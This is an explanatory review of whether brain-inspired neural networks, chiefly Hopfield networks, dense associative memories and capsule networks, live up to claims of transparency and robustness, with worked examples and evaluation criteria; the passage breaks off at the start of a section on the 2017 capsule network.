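# The track record of brain-inspired neural networks claimed to be more transparent

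## What was promised and how such promises are tested

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units. Since the early 1980s, researchers have proposed networks that imitate the brain more closely than standard ones, and have often said that these would be easier to understand or harder to fool. Judging those claims requires some vocabulary and some agreement on what would count as evidence.

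### How an ordinary network works

Each unit in a network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and sends on a number that depends on the sum. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and using a large set of examples with known answers. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. It does this by working backwards through the layers from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus. A second procedure, the optimizer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

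A convolutional network, for years the usual design for images, slides small filters across a picture. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere. Later layers combine edges into larger patterns. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, splits its input into pieces, such as word fragments or patches of an image. In its central operation, attention, it computes three lists of numbers for each piece, called a query, a key and a value. How closely one piece's query matches another's key determines how much of the second piece's value is passed to the first. The shares each piece receives add up to one.

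An engineer can print every weight of such a network, but this does little to make the network interpretable, because a large model has billions of weights and a single weight means very little by itself. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can correctly understand what a network computes and why it gave an output.

### What "brain-inspired" can mean

Ordinary neural networks already borrow from biology. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, lists units that stand for neurons, activation functions that resemble a neuron's all-or-none response, and adjustable weights in place of synapses. Designs called "brain-inspired" borrow more, in different ways. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) separates networks with brain-like wiring, which backpropagation can still train, from networks of a standard design with a brain-like learning rule,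 usually one that changes each weight using only information from nearby neurons. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list that includes theories of what the brain computes. A designer may therefore copy the neuron, the wiring, the learning rule or a theory. The learning rule is hard to copy because, as Etter notes, neuroscientists do not know precisely what it is.

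Most of the record concerns six families:

- Hopfield networks store memories as low points of an energy function, a formula that gives each state of the network one number, and recall a memory by settling into a nearby low point.
- Capsule networks arrange neurons in groups, called capsules, whose joint output is a vector meant to describe one object or part, and a routing procedure decides which larger object each part belongs to.
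- Spiking networks copy the neuron itself, with units that exchange brief pulses over time.
- Energy-based models give each input, or each pairing of a question with a possible answer, a single energy, and treat low energy as a good fit.
- Predictive coding networks follow a theory of the cortex in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and the mismatch drives both perception and learning.
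- The newest family takes in small controllers and, from 2025 and 2026, language models, whose designers borrow the wiring of animal nervous systems or the brain's mix of fast and slow processing.

### Why people expected transparency

Part of the appeal of brain-inspired networks is that people trust human minds more than they trust machines. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, that they cope well with conditions far from their past experience, and that these properties come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. A network that copied the right features of the brain might reproduce this good behaviour, in a form of intelligence people already know how to deal with. Gu argues more specifically, in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022),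 that standard image networks rely on different visual features from the ones people use, which would explain both why their decisions are hard to follow and why tiny changes to an image can fool them. If so, a network that saw more as people do should be easier to understand and harder to fool. Feather and colleagues add that sparse activity, with only a few units active at a time, can make a network's internal representations easier to interpret.

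These are better arguments for reliability than for transparency. Brains are not transparent, so a perfect copy of one would be just as hard to interpret. People can give reasons for their decisions, but Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the process behind a decision may differ from the process behind the stated reason. Mineault and colleagues warn that wholesale copying would also reproduce human flaws, and they recommend copying selected properties. Any gain in transparency would then have to come from the simplification a designer chose, such as one capsule per object, and each simplification needs its own evidence.

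### Three promises

Claims about these networks tend to conflate three promises: that a person can interpret the network's parts, that the explanations are faithful, and that the behaviour is reliable.

Lipton drew the best-known distinctions between kinds of transparency. He complained that papers called their models interpretable without saying in what sense, and he distinguished three kinds. Simulatability means that a person could work through every calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there is no such general guarantee for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms and limits the depth of its decision trees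 so that a person can simulate them.

Brain-inspired designs mostly promise decomposability, which means that each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. This is a weaker property than it sounds, because a reader can understand what a part represents and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

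A faithful explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Faithfulness comes up most often with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an ordinary network has been trained. A common kind is the saliency map, a heat map meant to show which pixels mattered most to a decision. Gu tested one popular method on a standard image network by producing maps for several classes from the same picture. The maps were almost identical, even for classes chosen at random, so they did not explain why the network preferred one class to another. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged the use of models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions. Such a model is supposed to avoid this problem because its own parts serve as the explanation, but whether they do still needs to be checked.

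Reliability is a separate matter again. It includes robustness, which means keeping accuracy when inputs are shifted, corrupted or deliberately altered.

Concept bottleneck models, which have no particular link to the brain, show how a network can meet one promise but not another. Such a network first predicts named concepts from an image and then predicts the answer from the concept values, so its middle layer reads like a checklist. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used a set of 36,369 X-rays, with ten clinical signs as the concepts and a standard grade of osteoarthritis as the answer. They retrained the models with only one slot in the middle layer, for the tenth sign. The true value of that sign alone predicted the grade with a root-mean-square error of 0.80. A network that had learned the concept and the grade together reached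 0.44 with the single slot, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten. The slot must therefore have carried information about the grade that the sign itself does not contain, which researchers call leakage. When the team trained the two steps separately, the error with the single slot was 0.79, so the leakage had gone. With all ten concepts it was 0.44, so removing the leakage had barely increased the error.

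The same team looked at bird photographs and found that the saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. This result is less certain than the X-ray result. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that saliency methods are poorly suited to these models, and *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) attributes the result to the data set, in which every photograph of a species has the same concept labels whether or not the feature is visible. The X-ray images are labelled individually, so the objection about labels does not apply to them.

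A model can also be dangerous even if it is readable and faithful. Lipton retells the case of a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. Being able to read the rule does give a doctor the chance to object to it.

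### Five tests

No single experiment tests all three promises. A baseline and an ablation show whether the brain-inspired part is responsible for a result. Attacks test reliability, and causal tests check whether a label is true. The scale of the experiment matters for all three promises.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | The new network beats a standard one of similar size, data and tuning | The standard network does about as well |
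| Ablation | The benefit disappears when researchers remove the brain-inspired part | The benefit survives without it |
| Attack designed for the model | Accuracy holds against an attacker who knows the design | Accuracy holds only against generic attacks or random noise |
| Causal test | Changing a labelled part changes the output as the label implies | The output stays put, or moves the wrong way |
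| Larger scale | The advantage persists as model and data grow | The advantage shrinks or vanishes |

The most common problem with baselines is poor tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested new optimizers whose inventors said they trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one, AdamW. Much of the reported improvement came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a small model, adjusting only AdamW's learning rate doubled its speed. None of the new optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

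One brain-inspired model was tested with both a baseline and an ablation. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, describes a small network with a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detail, modelled on the brain's hierarchy of timescales. It reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, ran the model on hidden tasks for *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, and it scored 32%. When ARC Prize swapped in an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer came within about five percentage points without any tuning and used less computation. ARC Prize also varied how many times the model could feed its answer back in and refine it, and found that allowing one round of refinement added 13 points. The performance was real, but the two-module hierarchy contributed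 little to it. The refinement loop was also part of Sapient's design, though Sapient advertised it less.

An ablation removes or disables one component and measures the effect. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes papers for often presenting many changes at once without this check, but also says that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. For instance, if each of two components can compensate for the loss of the other, removing only one may appear harmless.

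An attack has to suit the network it is testing. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network err, and attackers usually find one by following gradients, as training does, but to raise the error instead of lowering it. If a design blocks useful gradients, a standard attack can fail while the network remains just as easy to fool by other means. This false appearance of robustness is called gradient masking. Researchers therefore build attacks around the design, as Gu did with the "Vote Attack" for capsule networks. Tests with random damage can't replace attacks, because a network can do well on one and badly on the other. When Gu compared vision transformers with convolutional networks, the transformers coped better with naturally corrupted image patches but worse with patches crafted by an adversary.

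The causal test bears most directly on readable parts. It involves changing a part and observing the output. In a concept bottleneck model, this means overwriting a predicted concept with its true value. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes this as an operational test of whether the model uses its concepts correctly. The same test applies to a capsule that supposedly encodes an object's tilt, or to a neuron that its designers call monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one human-recognisable concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a successful result, in which accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters corrected one group of concepts after another.

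*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines failure precisely. Let R(∅) be the model's average error before any correction and R(S) its average error after a person has set the concepts in some group S to their true values. The harm is η(S) = R(S) − R(∅). A positive value means that the person's correct information made the predictions worse.

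Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. Espinosa Zarlenga defends some of it because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the missing information gets through some other way. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. A rising curve like the one above therefore shows that a network uses its concepts, but does not by itself rule out leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for benign leakage: a side channel should hold all the useful information that the concepts miss, and each concept's information should stay in its own slot. Verghese and colleagues proved that these conditions are not enough, since the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the second holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The network's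 final stage may have adapted to the combination of a concept value and the side channel, including their errors, so correcting only one can create new mistakes. Training the model to do well once every concept is correct did not reliably help when a person corrected only a few, as a busy doctor would. Adding a penalty for every correction that raised the error substantially reduced the problem.

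A result that is sound in a small experiment may not hold at a larger scale. The best of the new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Models can also become harder to read as they grow. Lipton observes that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and Verghese and colleagues note that concept-based models may contain hundreds of concepts, more than any user will check. A claim that has been tested only on small systems has not failed, but it does not yet apply to large ones.

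## Hopfield networks, from stored memories to attention (1982–2025)

The oldest of the six designs dates from 1982, when the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. The work earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Anyone can work through a small Hopfield network by hand, and a short proof shows that it always settles into a stable state. In 2020, researchers showed that a later variant has the same central equation as the attention operation in transformers. That shared equation does not by itself show that large language models inherit any of the original network's clarity.

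### The 1982 network

A Hopfield network has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1. A weight J_ij connects neurons i and j and is the same in both directions. No neuron connects to itself. The designer calculates the weights from the desired memories instead of training them, using a rule based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together. For every stored pattern ξ, the rule adds ξ_i ξ_j to J_ij, which raises the weight by one if the two neurons have the same state in that pattern and lowers it by one if they differ.

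Recall starts from some state s, such as a damaged copy of a memory, and updates one neuron at a time. Neuron i adds up its weighted inputs,

h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j,

and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the total is zero, it stays as it is. Recall ends when no neuron would change.

The energy function is

E(s) = −½ Σ_{i≠j} J_ij s_i s_j.

The half is there because the sum counts each pair twice. Since the weights are symmetric, the terms that involve neuron i add up to −s_i h_i, so flipping that neuron changes the energy by 2 s_i h_i. The update rule flips a neuron only when its state and its input have opposite signs. This makes the change negative, so every flip lowers the energy. Because the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop changing. Physicists call the state where it stops an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it are its basin.

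Suppose a Hopfield network of four neurons stores one memory, (1, 1, −1, −1). The weights between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4 are +1, and the other four weights are −1. If recall starts from (1, 1, −1, 1), only the fourth neuron is wrong. Its input is (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −3, so it flips to −1, which completes the memory. The other three neurons have inputs of 1, 1 and −1 before the flip, which already match their states. Before the flip, three of the six pairs agree with their weights and three do not, so the energy is 0. Afterwards all six agree and the energy is −6.

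The same network also has an unintended second memory, the inverted pattern (−1, −1, 1, 1). Every neuron has changed sign, so every product s_i s_j is unchanged and the energy is again −6. If the network starts from (−1, −1, 1, −1), it settles into this pattern. Six of the sixteen possible states differ from the true memory in exactly two neurons, and from these the network may end in either pattern, depending on which neuron updates first.

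Dehghani (2026) explains the limits of the proof in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. The proof requires symmetric weights and neurons that update one at a time, and it shows only that the network will stop at some low point in energy, which may not be the right memory. Storing several memories creates more false ones. For example, three stored patterns can produce a blend in which each neuron takes the state it has in at least two of them. In a large network, this blend matches each pattern in about 75% of the neurons, its energy minimum is about three quarters as deep as a true memory's, and it can be stable.

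False memories of this kind are one reason why capacity is limited. When the network is in a stored state, that memory pushes each neuron toward its correct state, while the other memories add effectively random noise. The noise grows with the number of memories, and once some neurons are in the wrong state, they can push others into the wrong state too. After Hopfield's paper, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that recall of random patterns in a very large network of N neurons breaks down at about 0.138N memories. A network of 400 neurons should therefore store about 55 memories. Dehghani simulated one with 18 memories and flipped 28% of the neurons in one of them, and the network recovered it perfectly. Above the limit, the network still has many low points, but they no longer reliably match the stored memories.

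This looked transparent because the designer chose the memories, a formula produced the weights, and anyone can compare the final state with the list of stored patterns. Apart from a constant, the energy is −½ times the sum of (ξ·s)² over the stored patterns, where the overlap ξ·s is the number of neurons that match a pattern minus the number that don't. A low energy therefore means a close match with one or more memories, or with their inversions. Dehghani says this form "makes the design transparent".

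Each weight in a Hopfield network is a sum of contributions from every memory, and as Dehghani notes, no single weight contains a readable copy of any of them. Someone who had only the weights of a large network, without the list of patterns, would find them hard to read. The network's behaviour is still easy to analyse because its connections are symmetric, but that symmetry is one of Hopfield's simplifications. Real synapses run in one direction, and a circuit without symmetric connections need not have an energy function.

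### Steeper energies and memories one can look at

Hopfield returned to the capacity problem with Dmitry Krotov. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square in the energy with a steeper function F:

E(s) = −Σ_μ F(ξ^μ·s), for example with F(x) = xⁿ,

where μ runs over the stored patterns. Setting n = 2 gives back the 1982 network, up to scale and a constant. With 100 neurons, a perfectly matching memory has an overlap of 100 and an unrelated random one typically has an overlap of about 10 in either direction. Squaring makes the match count 100 times as much as the stranger, while the fourth power makes it count 10,000 times as much. It therefore takes far more unrelated memories to drown out the right one, and capacity grows roughly as N to the power n − 1.

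Krotov and Hopfield checked this by storing 2,000 random memories in 100 neurons. Their formula for error-free recall gives a limit of about 11 memories for n = 2, about 360 for n = 3 and about 7,240 for n = 4. As expected, the networks with n = 2 and n = 3 failed, and the one with n = 4 mostly recovered its memories perfectly. For n = 5 and above, all 10,000 random starting states ended in a stored memory.

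The XOR function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, gives a small example of what the steeper energy adds. Krotov and Hopfield stored the four lines of its truth table, each with two inputs and an output, as four memories in three neurons. With n = 2, all eight possible states have the same energy, −12, so the energy doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With n = 3, the four correct lines have energy −24 and the four incorrect ones +24. An odd power also removes the unwanted mirror image, because inverting a pattern now changes the sign of its energy.

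The most important finding for interpretability came from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The network learned its 2,000 memories by backpropagation instead of storing patterns that someone had chosen. Each memory had one number per pixel and one per digit class, and the network classified an image with a single update. The pixel values of a memory can be displayed as a picture. At n = 2 or 3, the pictures looked like strokes and blotches, and most memories supported three to five different digits. Krotov and Hopfield call these features. At n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% supported a single digit. These are prototypes, which are blurred composites rather than copies of any training image.

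The prototypes also contributed substantially to the network's decisions. At n = 30, for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other memory contributed less than 90% as much to the decision as the leading one. This is better evidence than the pictures alone because it links a readable part of the network to the calculation that produced the answer. It is not a causal test, which would require deleting or editing the leading prototype. Test error stayed between about 1.4% and 1.8% from n = 2 to n = 30, so the gain in readability came with little loss of accuracy.

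Two facts limit how much we can credit to the brain-inspired part. Krotov and Hopfield proved that a dense memory with one update is, to a close approximation, an ordinary network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit applies the derivative of F to its input. For n = 2 this derivative is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the usual choice in deep learning. The displayed memories are the weights leading into the hidden units, and the steeper function made them look like digits. The pictures also depend on the data. Krotov and Hopfield point out that pixels have a natural arrangement that a person can look at, but genomic data, for example, do not.

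*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) found prototypes in the classical network too, so prototypes do not require a steeper energy function. Nine years after dense memories were introduced, *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) described their exact mechanisms as "still nebulous".

### The claim of robustness

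If a network compares an image with whole digits, altering a few pixels should not make it misclassify the image. Krotov and Hopfield tested this idea in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017, published in a journal in 2018). They trained networks with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST, again with 2,000 memories each.

One experiment started from random noise and adjusted the image along the gradient until a network classified it as a particular digit. For networks with low n, the resulting images were meaningless speckle, while for n = 20 or 30 they were recognisable digits. The n = 2 network classified the images made for it with an average confidence of 98.5%, but the networks with n = 20 and 30 gave those images only about 10%, equivalent to guessing among ten digits.

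The other experiment started from real test images. For each one, Krotov and Hopfield changed the pixels towards the network's second choice and stopped one step after the network changed its answer. They did this for all 10,000 test images and all four networks, then tested each set on the other networks. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images that had fooled the networks with n = 2 and 3.

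This shows that attacks on one kind of network do not transfer to another, but not that the steep network is hard to fool. When the attack targeted the network with n = 30 itself, it misclassified about 99% of the altered images. That figure does not measure the network's weakness either, because the attack keeps altering each image until the answer changes. The size of the change needed would be more informative, but Krotov and Hopfield did not report it. They argued, using sample pictures, that at n = 30 the altered images looked like two digits merged, or like one digit with the ghost of another, and that a person would hesitate over them too. An attack that looked for the smallest effective change, and allowed for gradient masking, might have found less visible changes.

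Krotov and Hopfield also tried something close to an ablation, putting steeper activation functions into standard networks without the rest of their design. These networks resisted attack better than ones with ReLUs but worse than the dense memories, so the steep function accounted for only part of the benefit. They said this needed further study and left convolutional networks for later.

Others soon repeated the conclusion without its conditions. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues write in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) that the energy function of dense memories "makes them robust against adversarial attacks", citing Krotov and Hopfield. Thériault and Tantari go further in *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024), saying that researchers found these networks more robust and much more explainable than ordinary networks with ReLUs. They cite the same two experimental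 papers on handwritten digits.

Thériault and Tantari's own contribution is a theory of why prototypes might help. In their model, one network generates noisy examples of a hidden pattern and another has to infer the pattern. They derived a formula for how well the second network resists attack and concluded that it clarifies why the prototype regime is robust. The theory assumes a very large network and random binary patterns, which are very different from photographs.

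Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, proved a guarantee for finite networks. Provided that the stored patterns are sufficiently distinct and recall starts close enough to the right one, recall succeeds even if an adversary corrupts a fraction ρ of the neurons in every full round of updates, as long as

ρ < ½ (1/n − 2(n − 1)K / Nⁿ⁻¹),

where K is the number of memories. When the network is far from full, the second term is negligible and the limit is about 1/(2n). That is a sixth of the neurons for n = 3, but only a sixtieth for n = 30. The guarantee thus weakens as n rises, although Krotov and Hopfield saw more robustness at high n. The two results do not contradict each other, since Gaikwad's is a cautious worst-case bound on recalling a memory and says nothing about classifying an altered image. But it can't serve as support for the earlier claim. As late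 as 2024, *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* still listed the link between n and resistance to adversarial examples as something to investigate.

### Deriving attention from an energy

Ramsauer and colleagues, most of them at Johannes Kepler University Linz, wanted a Hopfield network that could serve as a layer in a modern deep network. The neurons therefore had to take continuous values instead of just +1 and −1. Let x₁, …, x_K be the stored vectors and q the current state. Up to a constant, their energy is

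E(q) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i·q) + ½ q·q.

The dot product x_i·q measures how similar the state is to a stored vector, and β is a positive number that controls how sharply the network distinguishes between similarities. The logarithm is a smooth version of "take the largest similarity", so the energy is low when q lies close to something in memory. The term ½ q·q stops q from growing without limit. Differentiating gives

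∇E(q) = q − Σ_i p_i x_i, with p_i = exp(β x_i·q) / Σ_j exp(β x_j·q).

The weights p_i are positive and add up to one. This way of turning similarities into weights is the softmax function. At a resting point the gradient is zero, so q must equal the weighted average of the stored vectors. The update rule replaces q with that average:

q_new = Σ_i p_i x_i.

This rule never raises the energy, though proving it takes one more step than in 1982. With its minus sign, the logarithmic term curves downwards everywhere, so its tangent at the current state never lies below it. Replacing the term with this tangent and minimising the total gives exactly q_new. The true energy at q_new is no higher than the tangent version there, which is no higher than the energy at the start.

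Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state is (2, 1), so the similarities are 2 and 1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the update returns the blend (0.73, 0.27). At β = 5 the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the network has in effect retrieved the first vector. A second update barely changes the state at β = 5, but at β = 1 it gives weights of 0.61 and 0.39, and the state drifts towards an even mixture. One update can therefore be a poor guide to the state the network would reach by continuing to lower its energy.

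Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of random vectors such a network can store grows exponentially with the vectors' dimension, and that one update is typically enough to retrieve a stored vector if it is well separated from the others.

If the state is treated as a query and the stored vectors as keys, and β is set to one divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, the weights p_i are the ones a transformer calculates in attention. A transformer uses these weights to average the values instead of the keys, which Ramsauer and colleagues reproduce by multiplying the result by one more matrix. Dehghani points out that the match with the energy is exact when keys and values are the same stored patterns. A transformer normally learns separate projections for the two, in which case attention still looks up stored memories but does not necessarily lower this energy.

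### Does the equivalence make transformers understandable?

Ramsauer and colleagues used their theory to examine BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. They studied its attention heads, the separate copies of the attention operation that run side by side in each layer. For each head, they counted how many tokens, or pieces of text, it took to account for 90% of the attention weight. In Hopfield terms, this count shows whether a head averages over almost everything in memory or comes close to retrieving a single item. They sorted the heads into four classes by their median count. For a full input of 512 tokens, the classes are as follows.

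| Class | Tokens that carry 90% of the weight | Where it was common in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| I | More than 256 | First layer |
| II | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| IV | 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

The heads in class I spread their attention so widely that the exact input seemed to matter little. Ramsauer and colleagues proposed replacing them with a fixed averaging pattern, which would need about 95 times fewer parameters to set the attention weights. When they trained a smaller BERT, many heads in the middle layers switched to class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply. They asked whether the switch was useful or only a side effect.

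This is a modest gain in understanding. The count describes how widely each head spreads its attention, but not what information it selects or what it does with that information. The count can also be calculated from the attention weights without the energy function, and Ramsauer and colleagues say that other studies had made similar observations. They could only suggest that the heads in the last layers, which they considered the most promising to improve, gather the information needed for the task.

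A single Hopfield layer with known memories is much easier to explain. In *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits*, Bacvanski, You and colleagues (2025) built XOR and a standard error-correcting code into circuit designs, with one hidden neuron for each line of the truth table or each valid codeword. When one bit of a codeword was wrong, the neuron for the correct codeword became active and the network repaired the bit. The active neuron therefore shows which memory was responsible. The causal test works too. In the two-vector example above, deleting the first vector gives the second a weight of one, as its label implies. Bacvanski and colleagues, who include Hopfield and Krotov, nonetheless recommend the circuits mainly for their speed and stability.

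For two drug-design tasks, Ramsauer and colleagues stored the training examples themselves and used the attention weights to combine the examples' labels into a prediction. Their results matched or beat the best earlier ones. A chemist could in principle list the known molecules that contributed most to a prediction. But if the network had learned its own measure of similarity, it would be harder to explain why it treated those molecules as similar.

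In a deep transformer, the stored memories are intermediate vectors, because each layer computes its keys from the previous layer's output using projections learned in training. Nobody chose these vectors, their meaning is unknown, and they change with every input. Dehghani notes that the Hopfield description also omits multiple attention heads, feed-forward layers, normalization, position information and the residual connections that carry each layer's input past it. A transformer passes its input once through a fixed series of different layers, usually without repeating one update until the result settles.

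A more basic objection to the inference is that the equivalence is an identity between two formulas, so it can't make either easier to read than the other. Engineers already knew the attention formula but not what the learned weights represent, and rewriting the formula in terms of an energy function doesn't change those weights.

The Hopfield description is more useful for proving things about a whole class of networks. *Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC^1-Hard Problems* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a modern Hopfield network with a fixed number of layers, limited precision and a hidden layer that grows only in proportion to the input can do no more than a certain class of shallow logic circuits. If a widely held conjecture about such circuits is true, these networks can't solve some problems in general, such as deciding whether two tree diagrams have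 the same structure. Letting the network write out intermediate steps allows it to solve at least one such problem, tracking the result of a long series of shuffles of five objects. These proofs concern what any network of this design could compute, and would not help explain why a particular trained network gave a particular answer.

### Transformers built from the energy up

*Energy Transformer* (2023), by Benjamin Hoover, Yuchen Liang and colleagues, builds a transformer that fits the energy description completely, whereas an ordinary transformer fits it only partly. (Energy-Based Transformers are a different model.) The network applies a single block repeatedly to the vectors for an image's patches until they stop changing, instead of passing them through a stack of different layers. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a tutorial that Krotov co-wrote, explains that the block's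 total energy has two parts. An attention energy passes information between patches, and a Hopfield energy pulls each patch towards patterns the network has learned. Every part of the block follows from this total, so each pass lowers it, and the process settles because the energy can't fall below a certain value.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that the Energy Transformer was competitive at filling in missing parts of images, finding anomalies in graphs and classifying graphs. On images, it used far fewer parameters than a standard vision transformer. These are gains in performance and efficiency. The design also restores the 1982 guarantee that a single number, the network's energy, will fall as the network runs. But the network learned the patterns that define this energy, and the fall shows only that the network is settling. Someone would still have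 to work out what the patterns mean and test them causally.

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, used the theory to change ordinary transformers instead. The earlier derivation of attention had assumed that the neurons holding the memories react instantly. Without that assumption, they retain some of their previous activity. In a transformer this means that each layer mixes its own attention scores with a running average from earlier layers:

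h_n = α h_{n−1} + (1 − α) × (the scores of layer n).

The softmax then uses h_n, and each layer passes a matching share α of its input directly to its output. The change adds no trainable parameters.

Masumura and Taki trained each model with and without the change, under the same settings. With α = 0.5, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 22.87 to 20.70 for the small version of the language model GPT-2 and from 20.85 to 19.61 for the medium version. With the newer LLaMA design, it fell only from 14.49 to 14.29 on the same text collection. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, the largest vision transformer improved from 72.9% to 75.8% accuracy, but the smallest one got slightly worse.

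Besides reporting better scores, the same work helps explain why a deep transformer can fail and how to prevent it. The vectors for different tokens tend to become nearly identical in deep transformers, which destroys information. Masumura and Taki showed in theory and by measurement that the running average counteracts this. The individual heads and vectors of the improved model did not become any easier to interpret. The model also lets the two directions of each connection have different weights, and Masumura and Taki acknowledge in a footnote that the proof of a steadily falling energy then no longer applies.

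## Capsule networks as proposed (2011–2018)

A Hopfield network stores whole patterns and does not represent objects as made of parts. Geoffrey Hinton and several collaborators worked on a design intended to do so. Its units, called capsules, are supposed to record what is in an image, how each thing is placed and which larger thing it belongs to. If they do, a person could read from the capsules how the network has interpreted a scene.

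### Parts, wholes and pooling

A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. An image can also have a parse tree, which divides it into objects and their parts. Hinton, Ghahramani and Teh used such trees as a model's internal representation in *Learning to Parse Images* (1999) and reported promising results at separating handwritten digits.

Convolutional networks usually include pooling layers, each of which takes a filter's outputs at neighbouring positions and typically passes on only the largest. Pooling makes a network less sensitive to small shifts, but it discards the exact position of whatever the filter found. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang argue in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011) that after several rounds of pooling, a network can no longer compute the precise spatial relation between a nose and a mouth, which it needs to tell one face from another. In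 an online question session in 2014, reposted as *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and the fact that it works so well "a disaster". He conceded that pools with enough overlap do preserve positions, but he no longer thought this was the best way to represent an object's pose, meaning its position, orientation and size relative to the viewer.

The 2011 paper proposed capsules instead. Each capsule detects one kind of object or part and outputs the probability that it is present, along with several numbers describing its pose. When the object moves a little, the probability should stay the same (invariance) and the pose numbers change by a corresponding amount (equivariance).

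Capsules recognise a whole by checking whether the predictions made from its parts match. Suppose only position matters, and the centre of a face lies three units above its mouth and one unit above its nose. A mouth at (5, 2) implies a face centred at (5, 5), and so does a nose at (5, 4). A nose at (9, 4) would imply a face centred at (9, 5), which doesn't match the prediction from the mouth, so the network should not report a face. The full version multiplies matrices instead of adding distances, so it can also handle rotation and size. The matrices describe how the parts of a face fit together, so they stay the same from every viewpoint.

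Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang built only the lowest level of a capsule network, which did not yet combine parts into wholes. They trained a network of 30 capsules to take a picture of a digit, along with the distance to shift it, and draw the shifted picture. The capsules learned to output positions that moved by the right amount.

The link with the brain is a hypothesis about what the cortex computes. Hinton compared capsules to cortical columns, and his favourite theory at the time was that a column detects sharp agreement between high-dimensional predictions. Capsule networks still learn by backpropagation. A capsule has only one set of pose numbers, so it can't describe two objects of the same kind in the same region, which the 2011 paper calls a serious weakness. People have a similar difficulty with closely spaced objects, which psychologists call crowding.

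### The 2017 network, step by step

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, all at Google, described the first complete system in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). They assumed that vision creates something like a parse tree at each glance. Programs normally build a tree by allocating memory for new nodes, but in their network every possible node already exists as a capsule, and an image activates the ones that apply.

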